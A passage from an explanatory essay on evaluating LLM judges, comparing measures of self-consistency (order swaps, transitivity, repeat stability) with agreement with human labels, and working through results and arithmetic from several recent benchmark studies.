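| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 | 4.43 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 | 2.49 | 7.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |

Every judge was much less consistent on the hard tier. The abstract says that Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 fail on "nearly a quarter of difficult cases". That fits Gemini-2.5-Pro, but GPT-5-Chat failed on 44% of hard pairs, compared with only 14% of easy ones. A developer who tested GPT-5-Chat on answers from unequal models would therefore badly overestimate its consistency when choosing among answers from one model.

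A Gemini model wrote the hard-tier answers, which might give Gemini judges an advantage. Feng and colleagues had a Qwen model write new answers, and the IPI of the judge they retested barely changed (0.388 to 0.386). They don't report retesting the Gemini judges, but those judges also led on the easy tier, where most of the answers came from other companies' models.

The two measures overlap more than their definitions suggest. On the hard tier, Gemini-2.5-Pro's IPI of 0.250 means that it failed on an average of 3.75 of the 15 pairs per question. Those failures alone require 3.75 changes, close to its TOV of 4.08. The gap is less than one verdict per question for every judge in the table, so Sage's TOV mostly counts order flips a second time. The judges could still have more cycles than this small gap suggests, because a pair with contradictory verdicts can often fit a ranking either way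 and so hide a cycle.

Most of the flips don't seem to be due to chance. Feng and colleagues collected 20 verdicts on each of 800 pairs and concluded that a judge repeats its usual verdict at least 97% of the time. At that rate, chance would make verdicts flip on at most 6% of pairs, but even the best judge's verdicts flipped on 25% of pairs in the hard tier. Those 800 pairs may have been easier than the hard tier, but temperature tests also suggest that chance isn't the main cause. Qwen3-4B's hard-tier IPI stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 as its temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

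It is less clear whether judges become more coherent when they explain their verdicts. In Sage, the judge normally writes an explanation before its verdict. Without the explanation, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent on the easy tier. Results on the hard tier were mixed. Qwen3-30B's IPI rose from 0.413 to 0.649, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.467 to 0.349. Liu and colleagues found that ten models all became less transitive when asked to reason step by step about news summaries. They suspect that the extra reasoning introduces different standards for different pairs, as in the sugar example.

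Sage also checks whether a judge's separate scores for two answers match its verdict when it compares them directly. For GPT-5-Chat, the two matched 78% of the time on the easy tier and 42% on the hard tier. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 69% to 33%, although it had the best IPI and TOV. Both hard-tier rates are below the 50% that guessing between two answers would give, so tied scores probably account for many of the mismatches. If a judge gives both answers an 8, there is no higher-scoring answer for its direct verdict to match. Still, a judge that is very consistent on one measure can be mediocre on another.

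### Newer judges

Norman and colleagues provide the closest comparison for 2026 models. They tested 16 judges on pairs of answers shown in both orders. When the order was swapped, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs, which are harder. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%. But harder comparisons don't make every judge less consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February 2026, changed their verdicts on JudgeBench at a little over half their MT-Bench rates. The questions differ from Sage's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, and the researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which could have changed the results in either direction.

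In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested four older LLM judges for cyclic preferences. Each judge compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed how well the summaries hung together, only 0.8–4.1% of triples of summaries formed a cycle, against 25% for a random judge. Yet across the four qualities tested, between a third and two thirds of documents had at least one cycle.

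These figures are compatible because eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a low rate affects many documents. Some judges' cycles were also concentrated in certain documents. Mistral Small averaged about 2.3 cycles per document. If these had been scattered at random, about 90% of documents would have had at least one, but only half did. In its worst document, 30% of triples were cyclic, a higher rate than random choices would produce on average. Gupta and Kumar say the summaries of such documents typically differ only subtly in quality. A judge with a low average rate can therefore still produce worthless rankings for a few documents.

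### How many errors incoherence guarantees

Feng and colleagues go further and argue that TOV puts a lower bound on how many mistakes a judge makes. The argument is short:

1. Suppose the correct verdicts for a question form a ranking, possibly with ties.
2. The judge's errors are the verdicts that someone would have to change to turn its verdicts into that ranking.
3. TOV is the smallest number of changes that turns its verdicts into any ranking at all.
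4. The correct ranking is one of those rankings, so the number of errors can't be smaller than TOV.

Each question has 30 verdicts, so dividing TOV by 30 gives a minimum error rate without using any labels. For the hard tier, this rate is 14% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 22% for GPT-5-Chat and 30% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The first step assumes that the correct verdicts are transitive. If they form a cycle, as the coffee drinker's preferences do, a judge that reproduces them perfectly makes no errors and still has a TOV above zero. But most of the bound remains without this assumption. As long as each pair has one correct verdict, a judge that contradicts itself after a swap is wrong at least once. Its error rate is therefore at least half its IPI, which gives 12.5% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 21.8% for GPT-5-Chat.

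A more serious limitation is that TOV measures the distance to the nearest ranking, which may be very different from the correct one. A judge that always picks the first answer contradicts itself on all 15 pairs, so its TOV is 15 and, by the bound, at least half its verdicts are wrong. If no answers are tied, exactly half are wrong, so the bound is exact.

A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly coherent, like the judge that prefers exclamation marks. Its IPI and TOV are both zero, so the lower bound on its errors is also zero. But if the shorter answer is better every time, all 30 of its verdicts are wrong. Both measures are also zero for a judge that calls every pair a tie, and for any judge that gives each answer a fixed score and compares the scores, whatever the scores are based on.

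Real judges aren't this crude. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and for all of them the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. The example shows only that a judge with a low TOV can still make many mistakes, even though the bound proves that a judge with a high TOV must. Feng and colleagues also report that judges with lower TOV made fewer errors on labeled questions, but this is an empirical finding that doesn't follow from the bound.

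## The case that coherence is necessary but not enough

A judge that never contradicts itself can still be wrong about everything. People who think coherence is necessary but not enough therefore conclude that testers need both kinds of test, because failing a coherence test can rule a judge out but only agreement with human labels can show that it is any good.

### Reliability and validity

Exam designers have long distinguished reliability, which is how repeatable a measurement is, from validity, which is whether it measures what its users want to measure. A spelling test that gives each pupil almost the same mark every week is reliable, but it is not a valid test of arithmetic.

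On this view, coherence is a form of reliability. In the simplest test, repeat stability, a researcher repeats a comparison unchanged. Other tests change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers or the direction of the question ("Which is worse?"). Transitivity is slightly different because it concerns whether separate comparisons fit on a single scale.

Human agreement is only evidence of validity, because the labels may not capture what the user cares about. If the user cares about factual accuracy, agreement with hurried annotators is weak evidence, much weaker than agreement with curated labels.

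### How noise limits agreement

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how random errors in two sets of scores lower the correlation between them. Psychologists call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of judge × reliability of human labels)

Reliability here is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variance in a set of scores that comes from stable differences between answers rather than from random error. The true correlation is the one a researcher would find if neither the judge nor the people made random errors. These errors add variance to both sets of scores without making them rise and fall together, so they lower the correlation.

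Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the judge's reliability is 0.9 and the labels' reliability is 0.6. The observed correlation is then 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.59. Removing all random error from the judge would raise it only to 0.62, while removing it from the labels would raise it to 0.76. A low correlation can therefore be due mostly to random error in the labels.

A true correlation can't exceed 1, so a judge with a reliability of 0.25 can't correlate with any labels at more than √0.25, or 0.5. Coherence is necessary in this sense, but it isn't enough, because a judge with perfect reliability can still have a true correlation of zero, or even a negative true correlation if it reverses the scale.

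Coherence is also necessary only in a limited sense, because a less reliable judge can still be better. If the labels contain no random error, a judge with a reliability of 0.64 and a true correlation of 0.9 has an observed correlation of 0.72 with the labels, compared with 0.5 for a perfectly reliable judge whose true correlation is 0.5. A tester can also reduce random error, though not a steady bias, by averaging scores. If a single score has a reliability of 0.5, the average of nine such scores has a reliability of 0.9.

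What counts as random error depends on how the tester repeats the measurement. If a judge tends to pick the first answer, its verdicts look inconsistent only when the tester swaps the order of the answers. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the tester varied.

### Reliability figures that don't describe the judge

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) argues that some statistics borrowed from exam design can't measure a judge's reliability. Zhu wrote ten-item checklists for 15 science questions and built 210 short answers, each containing a random selection of the items, so Zhu knew the correct mark for every item. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each item as present or absent. It gave usable output for 180 answers, and 4.7% of its marks on those were wrong.

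Zhu first computed KR-20, a standard measure of an exam's reliability. It is high when people who get one item right also tend to get the others right. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks, so a perfect marker would have looked no more reliable than the judge.

This is because KR-20 depends on how strongly the items correlate with one another. For ten items with an average correlation of *r*, it is roughly 10*r* / (1 + 9*r*). The average correlation between items in the correct marks was 0.098, so even a judge that made no mistakes would get a KR-20 of about 0.52. When Zhu ran simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

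Repeated mistakes can even make a judge look more reliable. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the absent items and rejected 0.1% of the present ones, so its errors were almost all in one direction. They were also concentrated in certain questions and answers. When Zhu distributed errors at random at the same rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470, compared with 0.522 for the real judge.

The other two statistics look like estimates of how often a judge's pass/fail decisions are right. A perfect marker scored at most 0.68 on one and at most 0.85 on the other.

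Zhu tested a single judge on an artificially simple task, but the main objection is mathematical and doesn't depend on the judge. To learn about the judge itself, a tester needs correct labels or has to vary something about the judging, such as the wording of the instructions. Even then, a reliability figure depends on which answers are judged. If the random error in a judge's scores has a variance of 1, the judge's reliability is 0.9 when the stable differences between answers have a variance of 9, but only 0.5 when they have a variance of 1. This is another reason results from chatbots of unequal ability don't apply to best-of-*N*.

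### Estimating consistency and human agreement separately

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used the judge's original prompt and three variants, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms for a few words. They applied item response theory, a family of models from exam design that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their version, the answer being judged takes the place of the student, and each version of the prompt takes the place of an exam question.

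The model gives the probability that the judge's score for an answer is at least *k*:

P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β*ₖ*)))

The quality the judge perceives in the answer, θ, is the same for all four prompts. Each prompt has its own α, which is how sharply the prompt separates good answers from bad ones, and its own thresholds β*ₖ*. Each threshold is the quality at which a score of *k* or more has a 50% probability. The curve has the same shape as the one in the Bradley-Terry model.

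Fitting this model gives two measures of consistency. One is how much the relation between scores and estimated quality varies across the four prompts, which should be under 10%. The other is marginal reliability, the share of the variance in estimated quality that isn't due to uncertainty in the estimates, which should be at least 0.7. The plan is to compare a judge with people only if it passes both checks.

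None of the seven judges passed on every criterion. On text, such as summaries and dialogue, the judges' ratings typically correlated with human ratings at 0.2 to 0.5. On images, marginal reliability was higher than on any text benchmark, at 0.80 to 0.96, but the correlation with human ratings was close to zero. Choi and colleagues call this a "validity gap" and suggest that the judges may assess different aspects of an image than people do.

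The image results are an imperfect example of consistency without validity. The image judges were reliable on one measure, but they did not pass the wording check because their results varied by 16% to 132% across prompts.

Zhu also objects to treating a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, because the figure depends on how much the answers differ. It can also depend on the rating scale. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one, GPT-4o's marginal reliability for rating how natural a dialogue sounded rose from 0.57 to 0.95, so the same model went from failing to passing. The image judges used an 11-point scale, which may partly explain their high figures.

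### Judges that repeat their mistakes

Stability isn't enough because a judge can repeatedly give the same wrong score. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) compared two small LLM judges with nine human annotators. The annotators scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times. Llama 3 8B gave the identical score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the annotators' average, and were on average 23 and 10 points higher than the annotators' scores.

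Attenuation can't explain these low correlations. The average of the nine annotators had a reliability of 0.996, and the judges' scores barely varied between repeats, so the true correlations must be almost the same as the observed ones. This makes the result more convincing than the similar one in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, which describes its judges as "reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation". The annotators in that paper agreed so little with one another that even an excellent judge would have correlated weakly with them.

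Tiwari's study is small, however, and its answers all came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than any current chatbot. The annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967, high enough to suggest that the answers were easy to grade. The judges' performance varied widely by subject. Llama's correlation with people was 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics. Llama was the more repeatable judge and agreed less with people, but the margins of error for the two judges' correlations with people overlap too much to suggest a trade-off between repeatability and agreement.

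In a much larger study, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers, and collected about 541,000 judgments. For most of the judges, they also repeated each MT-Bench and JudgeBench comparison three to five times. The table shows results for four judges on JudgeBench, which uses curated labels. Repeat reliability is Krippendorff's alpha across a judge's repeated runs.

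| Judge | Repeat reliability | Verdicts changed by a swap | Labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 86.8% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of any judge on this benchmark, but it matched less than two thirds of the labels, and guessing would match about half. Gemini 3.1 Pro was equally repeatable and matched almost all of the labels. MiniMax M2.7 was much less repeatable than Qwen, but its match rate was 22 percentage points higher.

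When the two answers were swapped, Qwen's verdict changed on 37% of pairs, so at least 18% of its verdicts are wrong. But passing the swap test isn't enough. GPT-5.4 was more consistent than MiniMax on both measures, yet it matched fewer labels. JudgeBench has only 350 items here, so chance could account for some of that gap.

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found two judges with repeat reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10: Qwen 3 8B (0.992 and 0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988 and 0.125). This is what one would expect from judges that favor one position, since repeats keep the answers in the same order, though they call it the "consistency–bias paradox". Repeat stability therefore can't guarantee overall coherence, let alone validity.

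The position-bias figures may be too high. Norman and colleagues define position bias as how far one position's share of wins, counted over both orders, is from 50%. If the judge picks the same answer after the order is swapped, each position wins once. So without ties, the bias can be at most half the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. A bias of 0.192 would require the verdict to change on at least 38% of pairs, but the reported rate for Qwen on MT-Bench is 19%. The numbers would fit if the published figure were the gap between the two positions' win rates, about 60% against 40%. The share of verdicts that change is safer to use.

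A judge can also be valid for one purpose and not for another. Llama 3.3 70B matched 84% of the human preferences on MT-Bench, about a point behind the best judge, but only 66% of the correctness labels on JudgeBench. A developer who saw only the MT-Bench result would have had no reason to expect the lower JudgeBench score.

### Chance, ties and "kappa deflation"

Norman and colleagues also argue that raw match rates greatly overstate how well judges agree with people. On MT-Bench, the judges matched 79–85% of the human labels, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38–0.51. They call this difference "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They write that with three possible verdicts (A, B or tie), a match rate of about 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

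Chance agreement can't account for such a large difference. An 85% match rate gives a kappa of 0.70 with two equally common verdicts, and 0.78 with three. Kappa would fall to 0.48 only if chance agreement were 71%. With two verdicts, this would mean that the judge and the annotators each chose the same one about 82% of the time, but Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced.

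A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different pairs. The match rate leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them, although the paper doesn't state this. Suppose people call a fifth of the pairs ties and the judge never does. If the judge matches 85% of the other labels, it matches 68% of all labels. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.47.

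Two other results fit this explanation. With ties included, GPT-4's kappa in Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench data was also about 0.49. On RewardBench, where one answer in every pair is labeled as better, the difference nearly disappears. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 95.6% of those labels. Correcting that figure for chance, assuming two equally common verdicts, gives 0.91, close to the reported kappa of 0.90.

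If this is right, a kappa of 0.48 mostly reflects disagreement about which pairs are ties, not a failure to pick the answer people prefer. When people do have a preference, the best judges' chance-corrected agreement with them is about 0.70.

### Self-agreement in question answering

Many developers also treat stability as a sign that a model's answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this assumption. The study is about question answering rather than judging, but a judge that compares two answers also chooses from a short list of options.

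Fifty-three graduate students had models from the GPT-4.1 family answer four-option, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and competition mathematics problems (AIME). They collected 50 answers per question in each run, or 265,000 in total. Ding measured self-agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one.

Self-agreement predicted correctness, but only weakly. Its rank correlation with whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark. GPT-4.1 was the most self-consistent model but also one of the most misleading. On the science questions, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its runs, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62% of its runs and was wrong in 36% of those runs.

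The data have weaknesses. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which reanalyzes them, notes that the students wrote their own prompts and that there is no record of the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 science questions with a fixed prompt and known versions. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini model did (89% against 82%), although both got 48% of the questions right.

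Some of this stability came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across all the orders on only 56% of 48 questions. The model could repeat "C" partly because of where that option stood in the list, much as Qwen 3 8B repeatedly favored a position.

Agreement between different models isn't independent confirmation either. In a small additional test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got the same 15 questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Ding estimated that they would have done so on about five if their errors were unrelated. The models may share misconceptions from similar training data, although some of the answer keys may also be wrong.

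### Why consistency can't identify the right standard

There is also a purely logical argument that coherence isn't enough. If we reverse every verdict of a judge that never declares ties, the reversed judge changes its verdict on the same pairs as the original when the order of the answers is swapped. It has the same number of preference cycles and is equally stable on repeats, and its answers to "Which is worse?" are equally consistent with its other verdicts. But if the original was right 90% of the time, the reversed judge is right 10% of the time. Every test of coherence gives the two the same score, so none can show which judge is better.

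Janusko and colleagues found something close to this when they tested Llama 3.1 8B, which partly read the toxicity scale backwards. A few labels are enough to catch a reversed judge, but other wrong standards, such as length or politeness, are harder to detect. A judge that ranks answers by one of these can be perfectly coherent. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits many hypotheses equally well.

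Requiring coherence rules out most patterns of verdicts, but most of those it allows are still wrong. Six answers form 15 pairs, which gives 32,768 possible patterns of verdicts without ties. Only 720 of these are rankings, so requiring coherence eliminates 98% of the patterns. Only one of the 720 rankings is correct, and on average the 720 rankings agree with it on half the pairs, which is no better than guessing.

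Farquhar, Varma and colleagues made a related argument in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) about a method for finding what a language model "knows" without labels. The method searches the model's internal activity for a feature that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, as truth would. They proved that features unrelated to truth can meet this condition equally well. In one experiment, the feature it found tracked which of two random words the researchers had added to the text.

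High agreement with human labels doesn't by itself show that a judge recognizes correct answers. If the longer answer is correct in 80% of pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer will match 80% of the labels, even if every label is right. To tell this judge from one that recognizes correct answers, a tester needs labeled pairs in which the shorter answer is correct. The LLMBar subset with appealing but worse answers uses the same approach for several misleading features.

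Defenders of coherence can reply that real judges aren't a random sample of all possible coherent judges. Developers train them on human writing and human feedback, so few are likely to rank answers backwards or by the number of exclamation marks. If most judges apply roughly the right standard and differ mainly in how well they apply it, the more coherent ones should usually be more accurate. Coherence doesn't logically guarantee accuracy, so how closely the two are correlated is an empirical question.

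## How closely coherence and human agreement go together

The best evidence that coherent judges also tend to be accurate comes from Sage. Feng and colleagues ranked their thirteen judges by incoherence and by number of mistakes on labeled questions, and the two rankings were similar.

They did this with two sets of curated labels. One was the LLMBar subset with appealing but worse answers, and the other was 599 questions from RewardBench 2, where the judge had to pick the best of four answers.

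| Measure of incoherence | Correlation with errors, LLMBar | Correlation with errors, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPI (verdicts that don't survive a swap) | 0.802 | 0.890 |
| TOV (changes needed to reach a ranking) | 0.791 | 0.879 |

These are Spearman rank correlations. With thirteen judges, a correlation of 0.802 means that a judge's positions in the two rankings typically differ by a little more than two places. At 0.890, the typical difference is a little less than two places.

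With only thirteen judges, these figures are imprecise. If the judges were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.45 to 0.94 for the first figure and 0.67 to 0.97 for the RewardBench 2 figure in the same row. Some link almost certainly exists, but it could be moderate or very strong. The true uncertainty is larger, because nine of the thirteen judges come from three developers, and models from one developer often share training data and methods.

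RewardBench 2 is less independent of Sage than LLMBar is. The 599 RewardBench 2 questions make up 92% of Sage's 650, although the task and the answers differ. A judge that doesn't understand a question will probably contradict itself and also choose badly, so using the same questions could raise the correlation. LLMBar's questions are separate from Sage's, so its lower correlation is the better guide to how well coherence predicts accuracy on new material. Feng and colleagues compared LLMBar only with Sage's easy tier, but the hard tier would probably have given a similar result, because the two tiers rank the judges similarly (their IPI rankings correlate at 0.89).

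Both benchmarks use curated labels, so the correlations concern correctness more than taste. They don't show that coherent judges agree more with ordinary people's preferences. A judge's agreement with those preferences can differ from its accuracy in picking correct answers, as it did for Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

### TOV adds little to IPI

The table's two rows are so similar because TOV consists mostly of order flips. The minimum possible TOV, 15 times IPI, makes up 89% (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 98% (GPT-5-Chat) of each judge's TOV on the hard tier and at least 94% on the easy tier. On the easy tier, TOV and IPI also rank the thirteen judges in the same order, except for two adjacent judges, which swap places.

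The four correlations therefore amount to two, both about order consistency. Subtracting the order flips from TOV leaves the part that cycles and similar contradictions add, which has little relation to how good the judge is. On the hard tier, this part is 0.27 changes per question for Llama-3.1-8B, the least coherent judge, and 0.33 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most coherent. Since order flips can also hide cycles, Sage's correlations don't show whether more transitive judges are more accurate.

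### Why order consistency affects agreement

Order consistency and human agreement are linked partly by arithmetic. Suppose a judge has to pick A or B, sees every pair in both orders, and gets credit for each verdict that matches the label. Let *s* be the share of pairs on which it gives the same verdict in both orders, and let *a* be its accuracy on those pairs.

- On a stable pair, the judge picks the same answer twice, so both verdicts match the label or neither does. These pairs contribute *s* × *a* to its agreement.
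- On an unstable pair, the judge picks each answer once, so exactly one of the two verdicts matches, whatever the label is. These pairs contribute (1 − *s*) × ½.

Adding the two gives:

agreement = *s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)/2

Suppose two judges are both right on 80% of their stable pairs. The first is stable on 90% of pairs, so its agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77%. The second is stable on only 60%, so its agreement is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%. The nine-point gap comes entirely from the difference in order consistency.

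Suppose a judge is stable on 95% of pairs but right on only 60% of those. Its agreement is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.025, or about 60%. A less consistent judge that is stable on 70% of pairs and right on 85% of those does much better, with an agreement of 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.15, or about 75%.

The formula is easier to interpret in another form:

agreement − ½ = *s* × (*a* − ½)

A judge's margin above 50% accuracy equals its margin on stable pairs, where it picks the same answer in either order, multiplied by the share of pairs that are stable. If several judges have similar accuracy on their stable pairs, and it is above 50%, the more order-consistent judges must agree more with the labels. In that case, a correlation between consistency and agreement is not evidence that consistent judges understand the answers better.

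Order consistency also limits how high or low agreement can be. A judge that is stable on 60% of pairs must score between 20% and 80%, while a perfectly stable judge can score anything from 0% to 100%. So consistency raises the ceiling and lowers the floor. It helps a judge that is usually right on stable pairs and hurts one that is usually wrong. (When a judge may declare ties, as in Sage, the formula is only approximate.)

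Transitivity has a looser arithmetic link with agreement than swap consistency does. A pair that fails the swap test always gets exactly half credit. But if the labels form a ranking, three verdicts in a cycle can match one or two of the three labels, and three verdicts without a cycle can match any number of them, from none to all three.

### Ten judges on three tasks

We can check this arithmetic against real judges using data from Liu and colleagues. They tested ten models on three tasks and measured how often the models' verdicts matched annotators' labels. The tasks were choosing the more coherent of two news summaries, choosing the document more relevant to a search query, and deciding which of two events in a short story happened later. The labels for the story events are the closest to curated ones, because readers can usually determine the order from the story.

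The first four columns of figures below are their results for the news summaries, in percent. The last column is each judge's accuracy on stable pairs, calculated with the formula and assuming that the agreement figures cover both orders.

| Judge | Human agreement | Order consistency | Transitivity, five items | Negation consistency | Implied accuracy on stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.8 | 78.1 | 94.8 | 78.2 | 80 |
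| DeepSeek-chat-v2 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 93.1 | 84.9 | 81 |
| Phi-3-medium | 68.8 | 71.0 | 96.2 | 78.1 | 76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8 | 76.1 | 91.0 | 48.9 | 73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 65.8 | 74 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.6 | 66.9 | 92.8 | 75.1 | 73 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 59.9 | 95.1 | 51.2 | 73 |
| Zephyr-7B | 61.3 | 52.8 | 87.8 | 74.1 | 71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 58.3 | 59.3 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 64 |
| Llama-2-7B | 57.5 | 57.5 | 88.3 | 66.2 | 63 |

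Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B have the same implied accuracy on stable pairs, about 73%. Llama-3-8B's agreement with humans is four points higher almost entirely because its verdicts more often stay the same when the two responses are swapped.

The next table gives the Spearman correlation between human agreement and each kind of coherence across the ten judges, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results.

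| | News summaries | Document search | Story events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order consistency | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Transitivity | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.14 |
| Negation consistency | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

With only ten judges, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance. Order consistency clearly passes that threshold on two tasks, negation consistency barely passes it on one, and transitivity never does. So of the forms of coherence in this table, only order consistency has strong evidence of predicting agreement, and it also has the strongest arithmetic link to agreement.

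To check whether order consistency and human agreement are related beyond the arithmetic in the formula, we can correlate order consistency with the implied accuracy on stable pairs. For news summaries, the correlation is 0.87, so the more consistent judges also seem to have been better at picking the right summary. For document search, it is only 0.38. Implied accuracy on that task varies little, from 63% to 68%, while order consistency ranges from 56% to 87%, so the arithmetic explains nearly all of the 0.94 correlation between order consistency and agreement. For story events, the correlation is slightly negative (−0.28), though this could well be chance.

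Even the result for news summaries is fragile, because Liu and colleagues give two different figures for Phi-3-mini's order consistency on this task, 66.9% in one table and 46.9% in another. With the lower figure, the correlation between order consistency and agreement falls from 0.93 to 0.81, and the correlation with implied accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.32. The main table may contain other errors, since it gives Llama-2-7B 57.5% for both agreement and order consistency, on both news summaries and document search, and four identical scores are unlikely to occur by chance.

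### Why weak judges can look transitive

Llama-2-7B agreed with people on only 57.5% of the summary pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but 88.3% of its five-summary sets contained no cycle. Phi-3-mini is an even clearer exception on the story events. It was the most transitive of the ten judges, at 97.2%, and its verdicts stayed the same after a swap 85.5% of the time, but it agreed with people the least, at 60.2%.

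A weak judge can score well on transitivity partly because of how the test presents the pairs. Liu and colleagues' procedure asks about each pair of items in a list once, showing the earlier item first, then builds a graph from the judge's choices and looks for cycles in it. A judge that always picks the first item would reproduce the order of the list, so it would get a perfect transitivity score without reading anything.

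A partial bias has a similar effect. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 90% of the time would pass the five-item test 55% of the time, compared with 11.7% for a judge that flipped a coin. If the tester chose the order of each pair at random, the biased judge would pass no more often than the coin-flipping one. But position bias can't fully explain Llama-2-7B's results, because it picked the same answer in both orders on more than half the pairs. A judge with the same 90% bias that ignored the content would do so on only 18%.

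Results from the same models are further evidence that transitivity can change while agreement does not. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step about the news summaries, average transitivity fell from 91% to 64%, but average agreement with people stayed at about 66%. Order consistency fell slightly, from 66% to 64%.

Liu and colleagues suspect that shifting standards are the cause. Another possible cause is that the extra reasoning replaced some of the judges' position bias with random variation. When the content of a pair doesn't decide the verdict, a judge is right about half the time whether its choice is biased or random, so agreement with humans wouldn't change. But when the pairs appear in a fixed order, random variation produces many more cycles than position bias does.

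### Changing the prompt instead of the judge

Judges differ in more than coherence, so comparing them doesn't isolate how coherence relates to human agreement. Liu and colleagues therefore also varied the prompt while keeping the judge the same. They had GPT-4-turbo write ten paraphrases of the prompt for each task, then measured each judge's order consistency and agreement with humans under every version. For nearly all judges and tasks, the wordings that gave higher order consistency also gave higher agreement.

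Rewording the question doesn't change a model's general ability, so differences in ability can't explain this pattern. The agreement formula can explain it, because a wording that makes the judge favor a position more strongly lowers *s*, which lowers agreement even if *a* stays the same. The result is still useful because it suggests that a developer could compare prompts for one judge without labels.

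The relation was weaker for Gemma-2-9B than for Llama-3-8B. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's training made it less sensitive to how a prompt is worded. If so, its order consistency would have varied less between paraphrases, which would weaken the correlation with human agreement.

They also found that more transitive judges gave more stable verdicts. Transitivity and stability are both forms of coherence, so this finding isn't evidence about agreement with people.

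### General ability as a common cause

More capable models tend to give steadier verdicts and recognize right answers more often. The correlations across judges could therefore arise even if coherence contributed nothing to accuracy.

In *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025) report a result that supports this explanation. They had models judge contests between other models and measured how consistently each judge picked the same winner. This consistency correlated at 0.91 with the judge's own Elo score, a rating based on how often people prefer that model's answers to its rivals'. Judging other models consistently doesn't improve the answers a model writes, so a common cause, such as general ability, most plausibly explains the correlation.

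A common cause this strong could produce correlations like Sage's. If general ability correlates at 0.91 with coherence and at 0.90 with accuracy, and coherence and accuracy have no other connection, they would correlate with each other at 0.91 × 0.90, or about 0.82. Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 on LLMBar.

If ability is the main cause of the correlation, coherence is good at separating strong judges from weak ones, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro from Llama-3.1-8B, but developers can usually tell those apart already. Coherence might be much less informative about two judges of similar ability, which are harder to choose between. Sage's correlations can't show whether this is true, because the thirteen judges differ so much in ability.

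But ability doesn't fully determine coherence either. Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, was more coherent (had a lower IPI) on both tiers than GPT-5-Chat, OpenAI's flagship chat model when Sage tested it.

The overall figures hide a difference between kinds of question. These are the IPI scores on the hard tier, where lower is better:

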